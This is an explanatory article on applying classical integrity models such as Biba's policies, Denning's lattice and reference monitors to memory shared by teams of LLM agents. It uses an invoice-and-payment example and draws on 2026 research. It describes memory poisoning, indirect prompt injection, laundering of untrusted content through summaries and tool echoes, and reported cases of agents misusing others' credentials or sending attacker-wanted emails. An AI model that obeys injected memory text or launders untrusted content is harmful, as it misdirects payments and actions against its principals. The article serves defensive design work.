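# Classical Integrity Models for Memory Shared by AI Agents

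## Shared agent memory and what integrity means for it

Shared agent memory is a persistent store that several AI agents write to and retrieve from. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment service, by software that carries out the actions the model proposes. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so developers add an external store, which may be a plain notes file, a common knowledge base or a vector database (one that finds entries by similarity of meaning). *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a customer-support agent updates a billing record and the change reaches a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard and a compliance system's audit trail.

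A wrong entry spreads the same way. Computer security has formal models for keeping bad data away from important data. Most were written in the 1970s and 1980s for machines that many people shared, and researchers have been applying them to agents' memory since 2025. But these formal models were designed for ordinary programs, and several of their assumptions look doubtful when a language model reads the memory.

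A small company might run four agents that share one memory store. A Researcher reads the web, a Bookkeeper summarises incoming invoices into memory, a Planner assigns work to the others, and a Payer makes payments through the company's bank. The store holds a supplier's bank details, which the Bookkeeper took from an invoice; a payment policy, which the owner typed; and a secret salary file. All four agents could read the payment policy without harm, but one improper change to it could cost the company a lot of money. The main worry with the salary file is disclosure. The bank details are the awkward case because the Payer has to rely on them to do its job, but they came from a document that any outsider could have sent.

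### From writing to acting

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels through which an agent comes to write a memory item (one stored entry). An input may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, may tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The software may compress a long session into a summary when the model's context, the text it can process at once, fills up. And some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Unless an input dictates the content, the model's own judgement determines what goes into the store. The Bookkeeper has a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, and nobody reviews each sentence it saves.

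Software indexes each stored item and may later merge it with similar ones, shorten it or delete it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that once the system has distilled a bad entry into a general lesson, the lesson may rank higher in later searches and look more authoritative than the original entry did.

Retrieval happens when a new task arrives. Suppose the Planner tells the Payer to pay the supplier's June invoice. The software searches the store for items that resemble the request and copies the best matches, including the bank details, into the Payer's context beside the Planner's message. The model then generates its next step, which the software turns into a call to the bank.

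Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, write this sequence as three functions. In slightly simplified notation:

- Write: S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a). After the agent has served user u, whose input was x, with output y and actions a, the store changes from S to S′.
- Retrieve: z = R(S′, u′, x′). For a later user u′ with request x′, the system selects a view z of the store.
- Act: (y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z). The agent produces an answer and actions from the request and the retrieved text together.

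The function f takes x′ and z side by side. Nothing in its form confines z to the role of evidence.

### Why stored text can act as an instruction

Designers of conventional secure systems separate code from data, so that the text of a document is not normally executed as instructions. A language model lacks this separation. It processes every token (a word or piece of a word) in its context through the same attention mechanism, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains, and it learns to recognise instructions from position, formatting and statistical patterns. Developers mark untrusted text with delimiters and role labels, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these practices as useful but not a hard security boundary. Dash and colleagues add that a model cannot reliably identify the source of a passage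 once several sources share one context.

Measurements from inside a model also support this picture. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal states that instruction text and user text produce in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was about 0.61 at the input layer, rose to about 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell steadily towards the output. The model seems to partly distinguish the two kinds of text, then lose some of that distinction before it produces a response. This is one small model from 2024, and the distance has no natural threshold for "separate enough", so the result is little help in estimating how often a current model would confuse the two.

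This confusion can occur without hostile text. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies harmless material that looks like an instruction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and system traces, and treats it as a frequent cause of real failures. If the Bookkeeper copies "please pay by Friday" from an invoice into its summary, that sentence may later appear in the Payer's context with no sign that a supplier wrote it.

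Kenneth Biba proposed ranking programs and data by integrity level in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), one of the founding documents of integrity research. The report treats executing an object as a form of reading it, since a program gets its instructions by observing the place where they are stored. A program on a conventional computer can read a file without executing it, but when a language model reads any text, it may also execute it.

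### Subjects, objects and integrity

The basic vocabulary comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. A subject is an active entity, such as a user or program, and an object is what it accesses. In shared memory, the subject is an agent in a given session and the object is a memory item. Each agent acts on the authority of a principal, which is a person, organisation or service. In the example, the principal is the company's owner. A label is a record attached to a subject or an item that gives its integrity level, confidentiality level or both.

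A reference monitor checks every access by a subject to an object against a list of what the subject may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson's report found that GCOS III, an operating system of the time, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine. A language model with billions of learned parameters is a much worse candidate. The reference monitor for shared memory therefore has to be ordinary software outside the model, even if a model helps write the policy that the monitor enforces.

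Integrity is protection against improper change or influence, while confidentiality is protection against disclosure to unauthorized readers. In Lin and colleagues' adaptation of integrity to agents, saving or rewriting an item should preserve both what it reports and how much authority it carries, since an agent may later base a decision on either. For example, a summary of an invoice can reproduce every digit correctly and still do damage if it presents the supplier's request as the company's decision.

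Protecting confidentiality and protecting integrity are not fully symmetrical. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's report, notes that a subject cannot leak confidential information it has not read, but can introduce bad information without reading anything. Keeping the salary file from the Researcher prevents the Researcher from leaking it, but no restriction on reading will stop the Researcher from inventing an account number and saving it. Protecting integrity therefore requires either some trust in the writer or some check on what it writes.

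Integrity is also different from truth. Suppose the owner types the supplier's account number and gets one digit wrong. The item is false but has integrity, because the right person entered it through the proper channel and nobody has altered it since. Now suppose the Researcher overwrites that entry with a number from an anonymous forum post, and the number happens to be correct. The item has still lost its integrity, because a source with no authority over payments determined its content and could as easily have supplied a false number. MITRE's report states this limit explicitly, saying that a system has integrity if one can trust it to adhere to a defined code of behaviour, whatever the quality of that code.

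### Four failures of shared memory

Margalit and colleagues named four ways a shared store can fail and tested for them on MemClaw, a commercial memory service from a company that employs several of the researchers. They did not compare it with other products, so the figures describe one service at one time.

Unauthorised leakage occurs when an agent retrieves an item outside its permitted scope. Their example is a support agent that receives billing notes meant for the finance agents. In the small company, the Planner might find the salary file while looking for staff availability. Similarity search makes this more likely because it matches items by meaning without checking whether the agent is permitted to see them.

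Stale propagation occurs when an update fails to reach every agent, such as when one agent changes a customer's shipping address and another keeps using the old one. When MemClaw was set to finish processing each write before confirming it, all eight test facts appeared in the first search after the write, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds. But a fast store does not help an agent that retrieved the old address before the change and still has it in its context.

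Contradictions persist when two incompatible items stay active and a reader has no principled way to choose between them. MemClaw marked the older item as outdated in all 90 cases where both conflicting writes had entered the store, but its near-duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 writes before they reached the contradiction check. Repetitive test sentences caused some of those rejections, though Margalit and colleagues could not say how many. Such a filter is a risk for the company because a supplier's corrected bank details differ from the old ones by only a few digits. If the filter discards the correction as a duplicate, the Payer is left with the wrong account.

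Provenance is lost when nobody can trace an item to its writer, source and time. Margalit and colleagues call this "provenance collapse". It makes the other failures harder to repair. If two sets of bank details conflict, for example, nobody can tell from a store without provenance which set came from the supplier. In the tests, MemClaw reconstructed all 50 chains of four linked items with the correct writer at each step. However, the test program had written each link explicitly, which made the task easier than recovering links that an agent never recorded.

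### Contamination without an attacker

Much of the damage to shared memory can come from honest use as well as from intruders. Contamination is improper influence of a memory item on other items or on agents' behaviour, with or without an attacker. Yang and colleagues studied contamination without an attacker. In their opening example, a user of a hospital database asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the previous calendar year, and the agent confidently gives the number for the past 12 months.

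They wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Some redefined a term, such as "last year". Some changed how the agent processed data, for example by rounding costs to whole numbers. Others set a workflow, such as counting unique patients, when a later query required total occurrences. They then gave the agent related tasks that it had solved correctly without the stored convention. The convention changed the result in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace, and in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases. On the database with the 71% rate, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that gave the user no sign of an error.

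These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, since Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose tasks the conventions were likely to affect. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The mechanism probably carries over, though. The store kept the convention but dropped the conditions under which it was valid. A filter that rewrote each record before storage cut the Slack rate from 57% to 6%, but it cut one of the hospital rates only from 60% to 41%, because the convention survived in the program code the agent had saved with its answer.

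Results for newer models are more mixed. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) filled a shared store with the logins of 99 simulated users. Retrieval put another user's credential into the context for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, but the agents seldom used one. With ordinary notes, DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs. The study then tested a deliberately risky case, replacing the user's own credential with a single credential that belonged to someone else but was worded as the user's record. All seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, acted in the wrong person's account in 80% to 94% of these runs.

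Naming the owner in otherwise identical notes cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. This is strong evidence that a small piece of provenance can prevent harm, at least when it is correct. Much of the misuse returned when the notes gave the wrong owner, so the name has to come from an authenticated source, not the model's guess.

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) report in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that an automatic memory file in their own working team of agents held three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. They do not give the total number of entries, so the case shows that such errors can persist but not how common they are.

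### Six assumptions

The classical models would handle the company's store well if six things were true of it.

1. **Reading data does not change what a subject does**, beyond the choices its program already provides for. One of Biba's policies, the ring policy, leans heavily on this. It lets a subject read objects of any integrity level and makes the subject's own program responsible for validating them. The Payer's "program" is partly the text it has just read.

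2. **Labels can follow derived data.** MITRE's report observes that stopping indirect sabotage requires knowing, at each access, both the ultimate source of the information and the path it took. When the Bookkeeper condenses ten invoices into one paragraph, it is unclear which words owe what to which invoice.

3. **Someone can certify the procedures that raise integrity.** Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define certifying as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism. David Clark and David Wilson later built a commercial integrity model on certified procedures, which alone may change important data. An accountant can certify a short program that compares an invoice with an order. It is much less obvious what certifying the Bookkeeper would involve.

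4. **Separate checkers err independently.** A company asks two people to approve a large payment because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The seven models that So and colleagues tested came from four developers, and the same misleading record caught all of them in most runs. That falls short of a measured correlation between their errors, but it is a poor sign for a Planner that checks a Payer.

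5. **Authority is separate from content.** In a capability system, a subject gains access by presenting what Saltzer and Schroeder call an unforgeable ticket, and merely writing about a resource grants nothing. A shared store often keeps permissions as sentences ("the owner has approved this supplier"), and any agent that can write can produce such a sentence.

6. **Every flow passes the monitor.** Margalit and colleagues found a gap of this kind in MemClaw. When an agent requested an item directly by its identifier, the service checked which customer the agent belonged to and ignored its team and trust level, so an agent with low trust could fetch another team's item. The operator fixed this within a day, and in a repeat test all 36 such requests failed. Flows that leave the store altogether are harder to close. If the Payer pays the wrong account, the payment appears on a bank statement,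 and the Bookkeeper may read that statement the following week and save it as a fact.

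## Biba's integrity levels applied to a team of agents

Biba's model gives every subject s an integrity level i(s) and every object o a level i(o), and the reference monitor compares the two before each access. MITRE's report sets an object's level by how much harm tampering with it could do. Later teaching material, such as the University of Illinois' *Integrity Policies* (2009), treats the level as confidence that data is accurate or that a program will run correctly.

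The two tests give different rankings for the supplier's bank details. A wrong account number could cost the company a lot of money, so the item ranks high on the harm test. But the number came from an outsider's invoice, so it ranks low on the confidence test. Systems for agents generally use the confidence test, because software can record where a piece of text came from.

The company needs only two integrity levels, high and low. The payment policy is high, and so is the bank's payment service, since making a payment amounts to writing to it. Web pages, invoices and anything derived from them are low. The Planner and the Payer start high. The Researcher and the Bookkeeper are low because their job is to read outsiders' text.

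### Three policies and one theorem

MITRE's report offers three main policies, which differ in how they treat reading.

| Policy | s may read o | s may write o | Level of s after reading o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | only if i(s) ≤ i(o) | only if i(o) ≤ i(s) | unchanged |
| Low-water-mark | always | only if i(o) ≤ i(s) | min(i(s), i(o)) |
| Ring | always | only if i(o) ≤ i(s) | unchanged |

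All three share a rule for invocation, which is one subject asking another to do something. Subject s1 may invoke s2 only if i(s2) ≤ i(s1). The report treats invocation as a kind of writing, since a request changes what the receiver does. This rule applies when the Planner messages the Payer.

Suppose text passes from an invoice to the Bookkeeper, then into a memory item, to the Payer, and into a payment order. The report calls such a chain an information transfer path. Formally, it is a sequence of objects o1, ..., on+1 and subjects s1, ..., sn in which each subject sj reads oj and then writes oj+1. By the theorem, under strict integrity or low-water-mark, a path from o1 to on+1 can exist only if i(on+1) ≤ i(o1), meaning that the last object's integrity level is no higher than the first's.

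Under strict integrity, the read rule gives i(sj) ≤ i(oj) and the write rule gives i(oj+1) ≤ i(sj), so i(oj+1) ≤ i(oj) at every link and the level cannot rise along the chain. Under low-water-mark, the subject may start above oj, but reading oj lowers its level to at most i(oj) before it writes, and the same inequality follows. This proof does not depend on what a subject does with data between reading and writing, so it holds for a language model as well as for a payroll program, provided the labels are correct and every access goes through the monitor.

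The result does not extend to the ring policy, although the University of Illinois' slides state that it does. Under ring, a high-integrity subject may read a low-integrity object and then write to a high-integrity one, so information can flow from low to high. MITRE's report proves no such theorem for ring and says that the policy gives no explicit protection against indirect sabotage.

### The policies in the small company

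Strict integrity protects the payment policy well. All four agents can read it, and neither the Researcher nor the Bookkeeper can change it, whatever they have read. However, the Planner and the Payer can no longer open a web page, an invoice or any note based on one. The Planner may send the Researcher to look something up, but the Researcher may not report back, because replying would invoke a subject at a higher level. MITRE's report notes that a call with a return needs permission in both directions, so under this rule only agents at the same level can exchange requests and replies.

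The Payer also cannot read the bank details. Relabelling them as high would not help, because the Bookkeeper could then no longer write them. An honest invoice has the same low integrity level as a forged one, and the theorem rules out any path from either to a high-integrity payment order. The company needs that path whenever it pays a new supplier from an invoice. If the owner typed in each supplier's details, the Payer could work normally, and a company with a dozen regular suppliers might accept that. Strict integrity becomes less practical the more often important data has to come from outside.

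Low-water-mark allows a subject to read lower-integrity data, then lowers the subject's integrity level. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues apply this version to agents in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). An agent that reads untrusted data is lowered and may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. The Payer can pay the rent using details the owner typed, but once it reads the supplier's bank details, it drops to low and can make no further payments, even those unrelated to the supplier. If the Planner reads one of the Researcher's notes, it drops too and can no longer invoke the Payer. MITRE's report calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable" and notes that only a restart can restore a lowered subject's level.

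A variant allows the write but lowers the object's integrity level. If the Researcher overwrote the payment policy, the policy's level would drop to low. This makes the damage visible but doesn't prevent it, and Biba's report considers the variant unsuitable for a computer system.

Under the ring policy, the company can keep operating because the Payer can read the bank details, keep its high integrity level and make payments. The monitor still stops the Researcher from editing the payment policy, but the Payer alone is responsible for noticing a false account number or text in an invoice that is written to look like an instruction. MITRE's report recommended strict integrity and kept ring as the alternative for places where strict integrity was too cumbersome. An agent team seems to be such a place, so its integrity depends heavily on whether a language model can reliably notice these problems.

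### Can a language model read bad data without being changed?

According to Purdue University's slides, the ring policy assumes that subjects process their inputs correctly, while the low-water-mark policy assumes only that subjects do not introduce bad information themselves and allows that a bad source may contaminate them. The ring policy therefore depends on the first of the six assumptions, that a subject can read data without being changed by it.

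The assumption failed for all 13 models in one large public test with attackers present. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people tried to steer agents through text the agents would read, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

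The attackers had more help than usual, since they saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. The models also date from late 2025. But a rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred tries would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some targets probably resisted much better than others. Even so, an outsider who can send the company a hundred invoices has a good chance of succeeding.

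Newer models resist known attacks better, but progress is uneven. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left out AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, because leading models already resisted all of its fixed attacks without any defence. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise on average. The rate for GPT-5 was 26.3%, higher than for its successor GPT-5.4 (12.6%) or the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%).

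Reading can change a model's positions even when nobody is attacking it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 survey questions on political issues, gave them long political texts to read, and asked again. Depending on the model, 6.7% to 27.2% of the stated positions changed. When they measured positions by the tools a model chose for a task, 9.1% to 25.6% changed.

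This is weaker evidence against the assumption than the attacks are. An agent that reads a good argument should be able to change its position, and views on gun control are very different from account numbers. The more worrying result for the company is that GPT-5's actions changed more than its stated positions. After it did its own research on the topics, 9.9% of its tool choices had changed, compared with 1.7% of its stated positions. Asking the Payer whether an invoice has influenced it would therefore be a poor check.

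These results show that the ring policy is unsafe when the model has to validate its own input, because a bad invoice can change the part of the Payer that should catch it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. The ring policy remains reasonable where ordinary software does the validating, for example by comparing each account number with a list the owner has approved.

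### Label creep

That leaves strict integrity and low-water-mark, and low-water-mark is the natural choice for agents that have to read outside text. Its main drawback is label creep, where most agents and items drift towards the most restrictive label (for integrity, the lowest one). According to slides from the University of Illinois, subjects' levels sink as a system runs, and soon no subject can write to high-integrity objects.

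A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 5% of the items in a store are low and that an agent reads 20 items in a session, each drawn independently. The agent stays high only if all 20 are high, which has probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. After 60 items the probability is below 0.05. Real retrieval is not independent, since it picks items that resemble the task. A Payer that mostly looks up the owner's policies would be more likely to stay high than these figures suggest, and one that mostly looks up invoices would be much less likely to.

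The store also gets worse as agents write to it. Let p be the share of low items. In each round, agents rewrite a share r of the store, and each rewritten item draws on k retrieved items. A rewritten item is high only if all k of its sources were high, which has probability (1−p)^k. The new share is therefore

p' = (1−r)p + r[1−(1−p)^k].

With p = 0.05, k = 5 and r = 0.2, the share of low-integrity items rises from 0.05 to 0.085, 0.140 and 0.218 in the first three rounds, and passes one half in the sixth. As long as agents combine two or more items at a time, the share keeps rising until no high-integrity items are left, because a mixture is more likely than a single item to contain low-integrity information.

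The owner could counter this by endorsing items, which means deliberately raising their integrity level after a check. To hold the share at 5% in this example, the owner would have to endorse about 41% of the low items in every round, which is a lot of checking for a small company that bought agents to save time.

FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), already uses the rule behind this arithmetic. It labels every response from the model with the combined labels of everything in the model's context. The paper describes this as sound but possibly too conservative. It points to an alternative that estimates which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that the new response can carry a less restrictive label. FIDES does not use this method.

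Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far a better arrangement of the team could slow label creep. They simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents on thousands of tasks, each a set of tool calls, without running a language model. Their labels marked sensitive rather than untrusted information, but an agent picked up the more restrictive label on contact in the same way. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the restrictive label or ran under it.

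Teams did best when agents could pass results directly to whoever needed them. When 4 of a task's 20 calls carried the restrictive label, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal network. Larger teams spread the label less but had more connections to monitor. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. For the company, this suggests leaving all invoice reading to the Bookkeeper and not passing every message through the Planner.

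No arrangement removed the problem, not even the ideal network. The measure probably overstates the practical loss, since a real policy would block only some of the calls that the measure counts. Even so, the simulation supports Gregory and colleagues' conclusion that a system of this kind eventually needs some authorised way to relax labels.

### Counting the model as an untrusted source

Under low-water-mark, a Planner that has read only the owner's policy may still write high items, even though language models sometimes make things up. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that an agent's output is trustworthy just because its inputs were. It is a design for protecting agents' memory, modelled on the hardware that checks a program's access to a computer's memory. Nobody has implemented it yet, so nobody has measured how well it stops attacks or how usable it is.

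Each memory item in ClawMMU has a level of authority. The lowest is Evidence, which the model may read but never act on. The highest is Policy, for content the owner has approved. Under the inheritance rule, a derived item gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and the model counts as an input with the lowest authority. Everything an agent writes is therefore Evidence until the owner raises its level, directly or through an approval given in advance. If the Planner turned the owner's payment policy into a checklist, the checklist would be Evidence even if every line were correct.

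Hu and colleagues describe the inheritance rule as Biba's low-water-mark policy, but counting the model as an input makes the rule considerably stricter than that policy. In the formula for label creep, the term in square brackets becomes 1, because every rewritten item is low whatever its sources were. With the same illustrative figures, the low share rises from 0.05 to 0.24, then 0.39, then 0.51 over three rounds. If a team writes most of its own memory, nearly all of that memory would soon be Evidence.

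The design can tolerate this because the monitor checks the arguments of each tool call rather than disabling an agent because of low items. For a payment, the payee must trace back to content with enough authority, or the owner must approve the call. The Payer can read the supplier's invoice and still pay the rent to an account the owner entered, but it needs the owner's approval to send money to an account number that came from the invoice.

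ClawMMU gives up control over the model's decision to make a call, which Hu and colleagues say no label can capture. A misleading invoice could still lead the Payer to pay an approved supplier twice.

A stricter rule covers standing permissions, such as one to pay the rent every month. These apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context in which the agent proposes the call. Since everything agents write counts as Evidence, a Payer that has read any colleague's note would presumably have to ask the owner about the rent as well. For payments made under standing permissions, this brings back the low-water-mark problem of one bad read. How often the owner has to approve something may decide whether the design is practical, and Hu and colleagues plan to measure it. (The design also includes revocation counters, for withdrawing a source after agents have used it.)

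### Fresh sessions, labels on items and quarantined readers

The easiest way to restore a lowered agent is to restart it. MITRE's report treated reinitialising a subject as a serious drawback, but an agent's session is easy to end and replace. Shorter sessions also make a drop less likely. If the Payer reads 5 items in a session instead of 20, it stays high with probability 0.77 instead of 0.36. However, a new session reads from the same store, so if the task requires the bank details, the Payer drops again as soon as it retrieves them. Anything the old session passes on in a summary must also stay low, or the restart will make untrusted content appear trusted.

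*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, labels each memory item separately. It points out that combining labels over a whole session marks everything in it as both untrusted and secret, which makes most of the memory unusable. With separate labels, an untrusted web page does not affect the label on the owner's policy stored beside it.

Labeling items separately helps less once several items share a context, because the model mixes its inputs and nobody can reliably tell which ones shaped a given sentence. AgentKernel also marks retrieved memory as non-executable data, but the competition results give little reason to expect a model to respect that mark every time. Item labels therefore work best when software can trace a specific value, such as an account number, without relying on the model.

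A quarantined reader keeps untrusted text away from the agent that acts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the original version, Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data and a privileged model uses the tools without ever seeing that data. In the company, a quarantined model would read the invoice and the Payer would never see its text. The quarantined model's answer still needs a label. In *SPA* (2026), a system for agents with persistent memory, the answer inherits the labels of everything the quarantined model read, so passing text through that model cannot raise the text's integrity.

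APPA makes the quarantine temporary. An agent that needs to read something untrusted starts a disposable copy of itself, called a child branch. The child inherits the agent's current label, and any further restrictions apply only to the child. Before the child reads anything, the parent fixes the form of the answer, such as a whole number within a range or a choice from a closed list. The answer cannot contain free text, so an instruction hidden in an invoice, for example, has no obvious way to reach the parent.

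Kravchenko and colleagues tested this with repeated runs of 20 multi-step office tasks. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the runs. Completion fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without APPA's remedy plans, which show a blocked agent what would make its action permissible. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. These drops in completion suggest roughly how much work a purely restrictive monitor would prevent, at least on tasks chosen to test recovery.

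An answer can fit a fixed form and still be false, as Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a child agent that has read a forged invoice can return the attacker's account number in the correct format. The form gives much better protection if the child may only choose from suppliers the owner has already approved, because the worst it can then do is pick the wrong one. But a new supplier's account cannot be on a closed list, so someone still has to decide whether to trust the number. In APPA, whoever sets up the system makes this choice explicitly.

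*PerMIT* (2026) places that decision at the moment of use. Its planning model receives opaque references to untrusted memory, never the text itself. Before the text can reach a tool, the system displays it word for word, and someone or something must accept it for that particular tool. The paper says that everything then depends on this one decision. The company's owner would have to compare the account number with something the invoice did not supply, such as a number the supplier confirms by phone, because a forged number looks the same as a real one.

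## Keeping an item's origin through summaries, tool outputs and new sessions

The owner will think of phoning the supplier only if the system still has a record that the account number came from an invoice. By the time the Payer needs the number, the Bookkeeper may have condensed ten invoices into one note, a tool may have copied the note into a spreadsheet, and the session in which the Bookkeeper read the invoices may have ended weeks ago. The second of the six assumptions is that a label can stay attached to data through all these steps.

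The classical rule for labeling derived data comes from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Data computed from several inputs takes the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join.

For integrity, the join of high and low is low, as under the low-water-mark rule. The lattice becomes more useful when a label also covers confidentiality. The salary file is secret and has high integrity, while an invoice is not secret and has low integrity. Neither label is more restrictive overall, but their join is secret with low integrity. A note that draws on both should therefore reach neither outsiders nor the payment service.

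Joins also suit long-lived memory because software can label a new item from the labels of its immediate inputs, without going back through their history. This works because joining two labels and then a third gives the same result as joining all three at once. But if the software omits an input at any step, every label derived from the result can be wrong.

In an ordinary program, software can trace which inputs produced a result. If a line of code adds a price and a tax, the total depends only on those two values. A language model mixes everything in its context, so software can't trace its output to particular inputs in the same way. Suppose the Bookkeeper has the payment policy and ten invoices in its context and writes one sentence about the policy. The system can label the sentence low integrity because the invoices were there, or it can estimate that only the policy mattered and label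 it high. Counting every input (a conservative join) is safe but causes label creep. Estimating keeps more items usable, but the estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can try to make it wrong.

### Counting every input or guessing which ones mattered

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, conservatively treat the model as a black box and assume that any untrusted input could compromise whatever it does next. In one of their examples, a system appends an outside file of medical studies to a clinic's own notes without reading either file. The combined file must still count as untrusted because it contains the outsider's text. Their design hides such content from the model that plans the work. They prove that an outsider then cannot influence the plan, although the outsider may still influence the data that the plan processes.

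An integrity label has to track everything that influenced a conclusion, including influences the model doesn't report. Asking the Bookkeeper which sources it used would be easier, but a list of citations records only the evidence that supports the conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this evidence from the material that influenced the conclusion, and notes that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting anything.

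*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) lets the operator choose between counting and estimating. It signs each memory item with its writer's cryptographic key, but a signature only shows who wrote the item. If the Bookkeeper summarizes a forged invoice, the summary still carries a genuine Bookkeeper signature. So MemLineage also links each new item to its "parents", the items that were in the model's context when it was written. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new item.

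Distrust runs from 0 for trusted items to 3 for external ones. A new item c gets

distrust(c) = the maximum of distrust(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > t,

where t is a threshold that the operator sets. If every weight is 1 and t is below 1, this is Denning's join over all the recorded parents. If a second model estimates the weights, it is a join over only the parents which that model considers important.

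Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link in a chain from an untrusted item has a weight above t, the last item in the chain is untrusted too. This holds because each item takes the maximum over its strong parents, so distrust passes along one link at a time. The theorem doesn't establish whether the links will stay strong, so they simulated a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each further summary. With t = 0.3, the untrusted label survived a chain of three summaries but not a chain of five, where the last weight was about 0.22. When the software gave every parent a weight of 1, the label survived at every length they tested. A threshold that looks safe after one summary can fail when agents summarise each other's summaries.

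An item counts as trusted if none of its parents has a weight above the threshold t. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that this is the most permissive default for the check on sensitive actions, and that an attacker can exploit it by pushing every weight below t.

They also ran the system with live models. In one session, an agent summarised an outsider's document into memory. In the next, it retrieved only the summary and could send an email that the outsider wanted sent. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%, but the label survived both the summary and the change of session.

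### Three ways to launder an item

Laundering is a transformation after which untrusted content appears trusted. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three channels for it:

- In a self-summary, an agent rewrites untrusted text in its own words and saves the result as its own note. The Bookkeeper's note about a supplier's account looks like any other note by the Bookkeeper.
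- In a trusted-tool echo, a trusted tool returns content that an outsider supplied. If the Bookkeeper enters the invoice's account number in the company's supplier spreadsheet, the Payer may later receive it as the company's own data.
- In false corroboration, several untrusted items agree with one another. Three invoices from one outsider can look like three sources for the same account number.

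Self-summaries and tool echoes are part of the Bookkeeper's normal work, so the company cannot simply forbid them.

Louck argues that a defence should not base an item's authority on its content or its derivation links, because laundering can change both. Louck orders the authority labels as untrusted < agent < trusted and writes D(x) for the label that a defence D gives to item x. The defence is non-malleable if laundering alone never raises an item's label, meaning that D(L(x)) ≤ D(x) for every item x and every sequence L of laundering steps. Otherwise, it is malleable.

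Louck's own system, TMA-NM, records an item's origin when the item enters memory. It determines the origin from the channel through which the item arrived and ignores any claims the item contains about itself. Content from an untrusted channel cannot drive a consequential action such as a payment, and anything an agent derives from that content stays untrusted. TMA-NM also extends the conservative join to tools by giving a tool's output the lowest trust level among the inputs to that call.

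An agent can still act on an untrusted value if at least two independent trusted principals confirm it, or if the user approves that particular action. The approval is valid once, for a specific tool, value and amount, so nobody can swap the account number after the user has agreed. For a new supplier, the Payer might need matching answers from a bank's account check and a business register; more copies of the invoice would not count as confirmation. A later section considers whether sources like the bank and the register are really independent.

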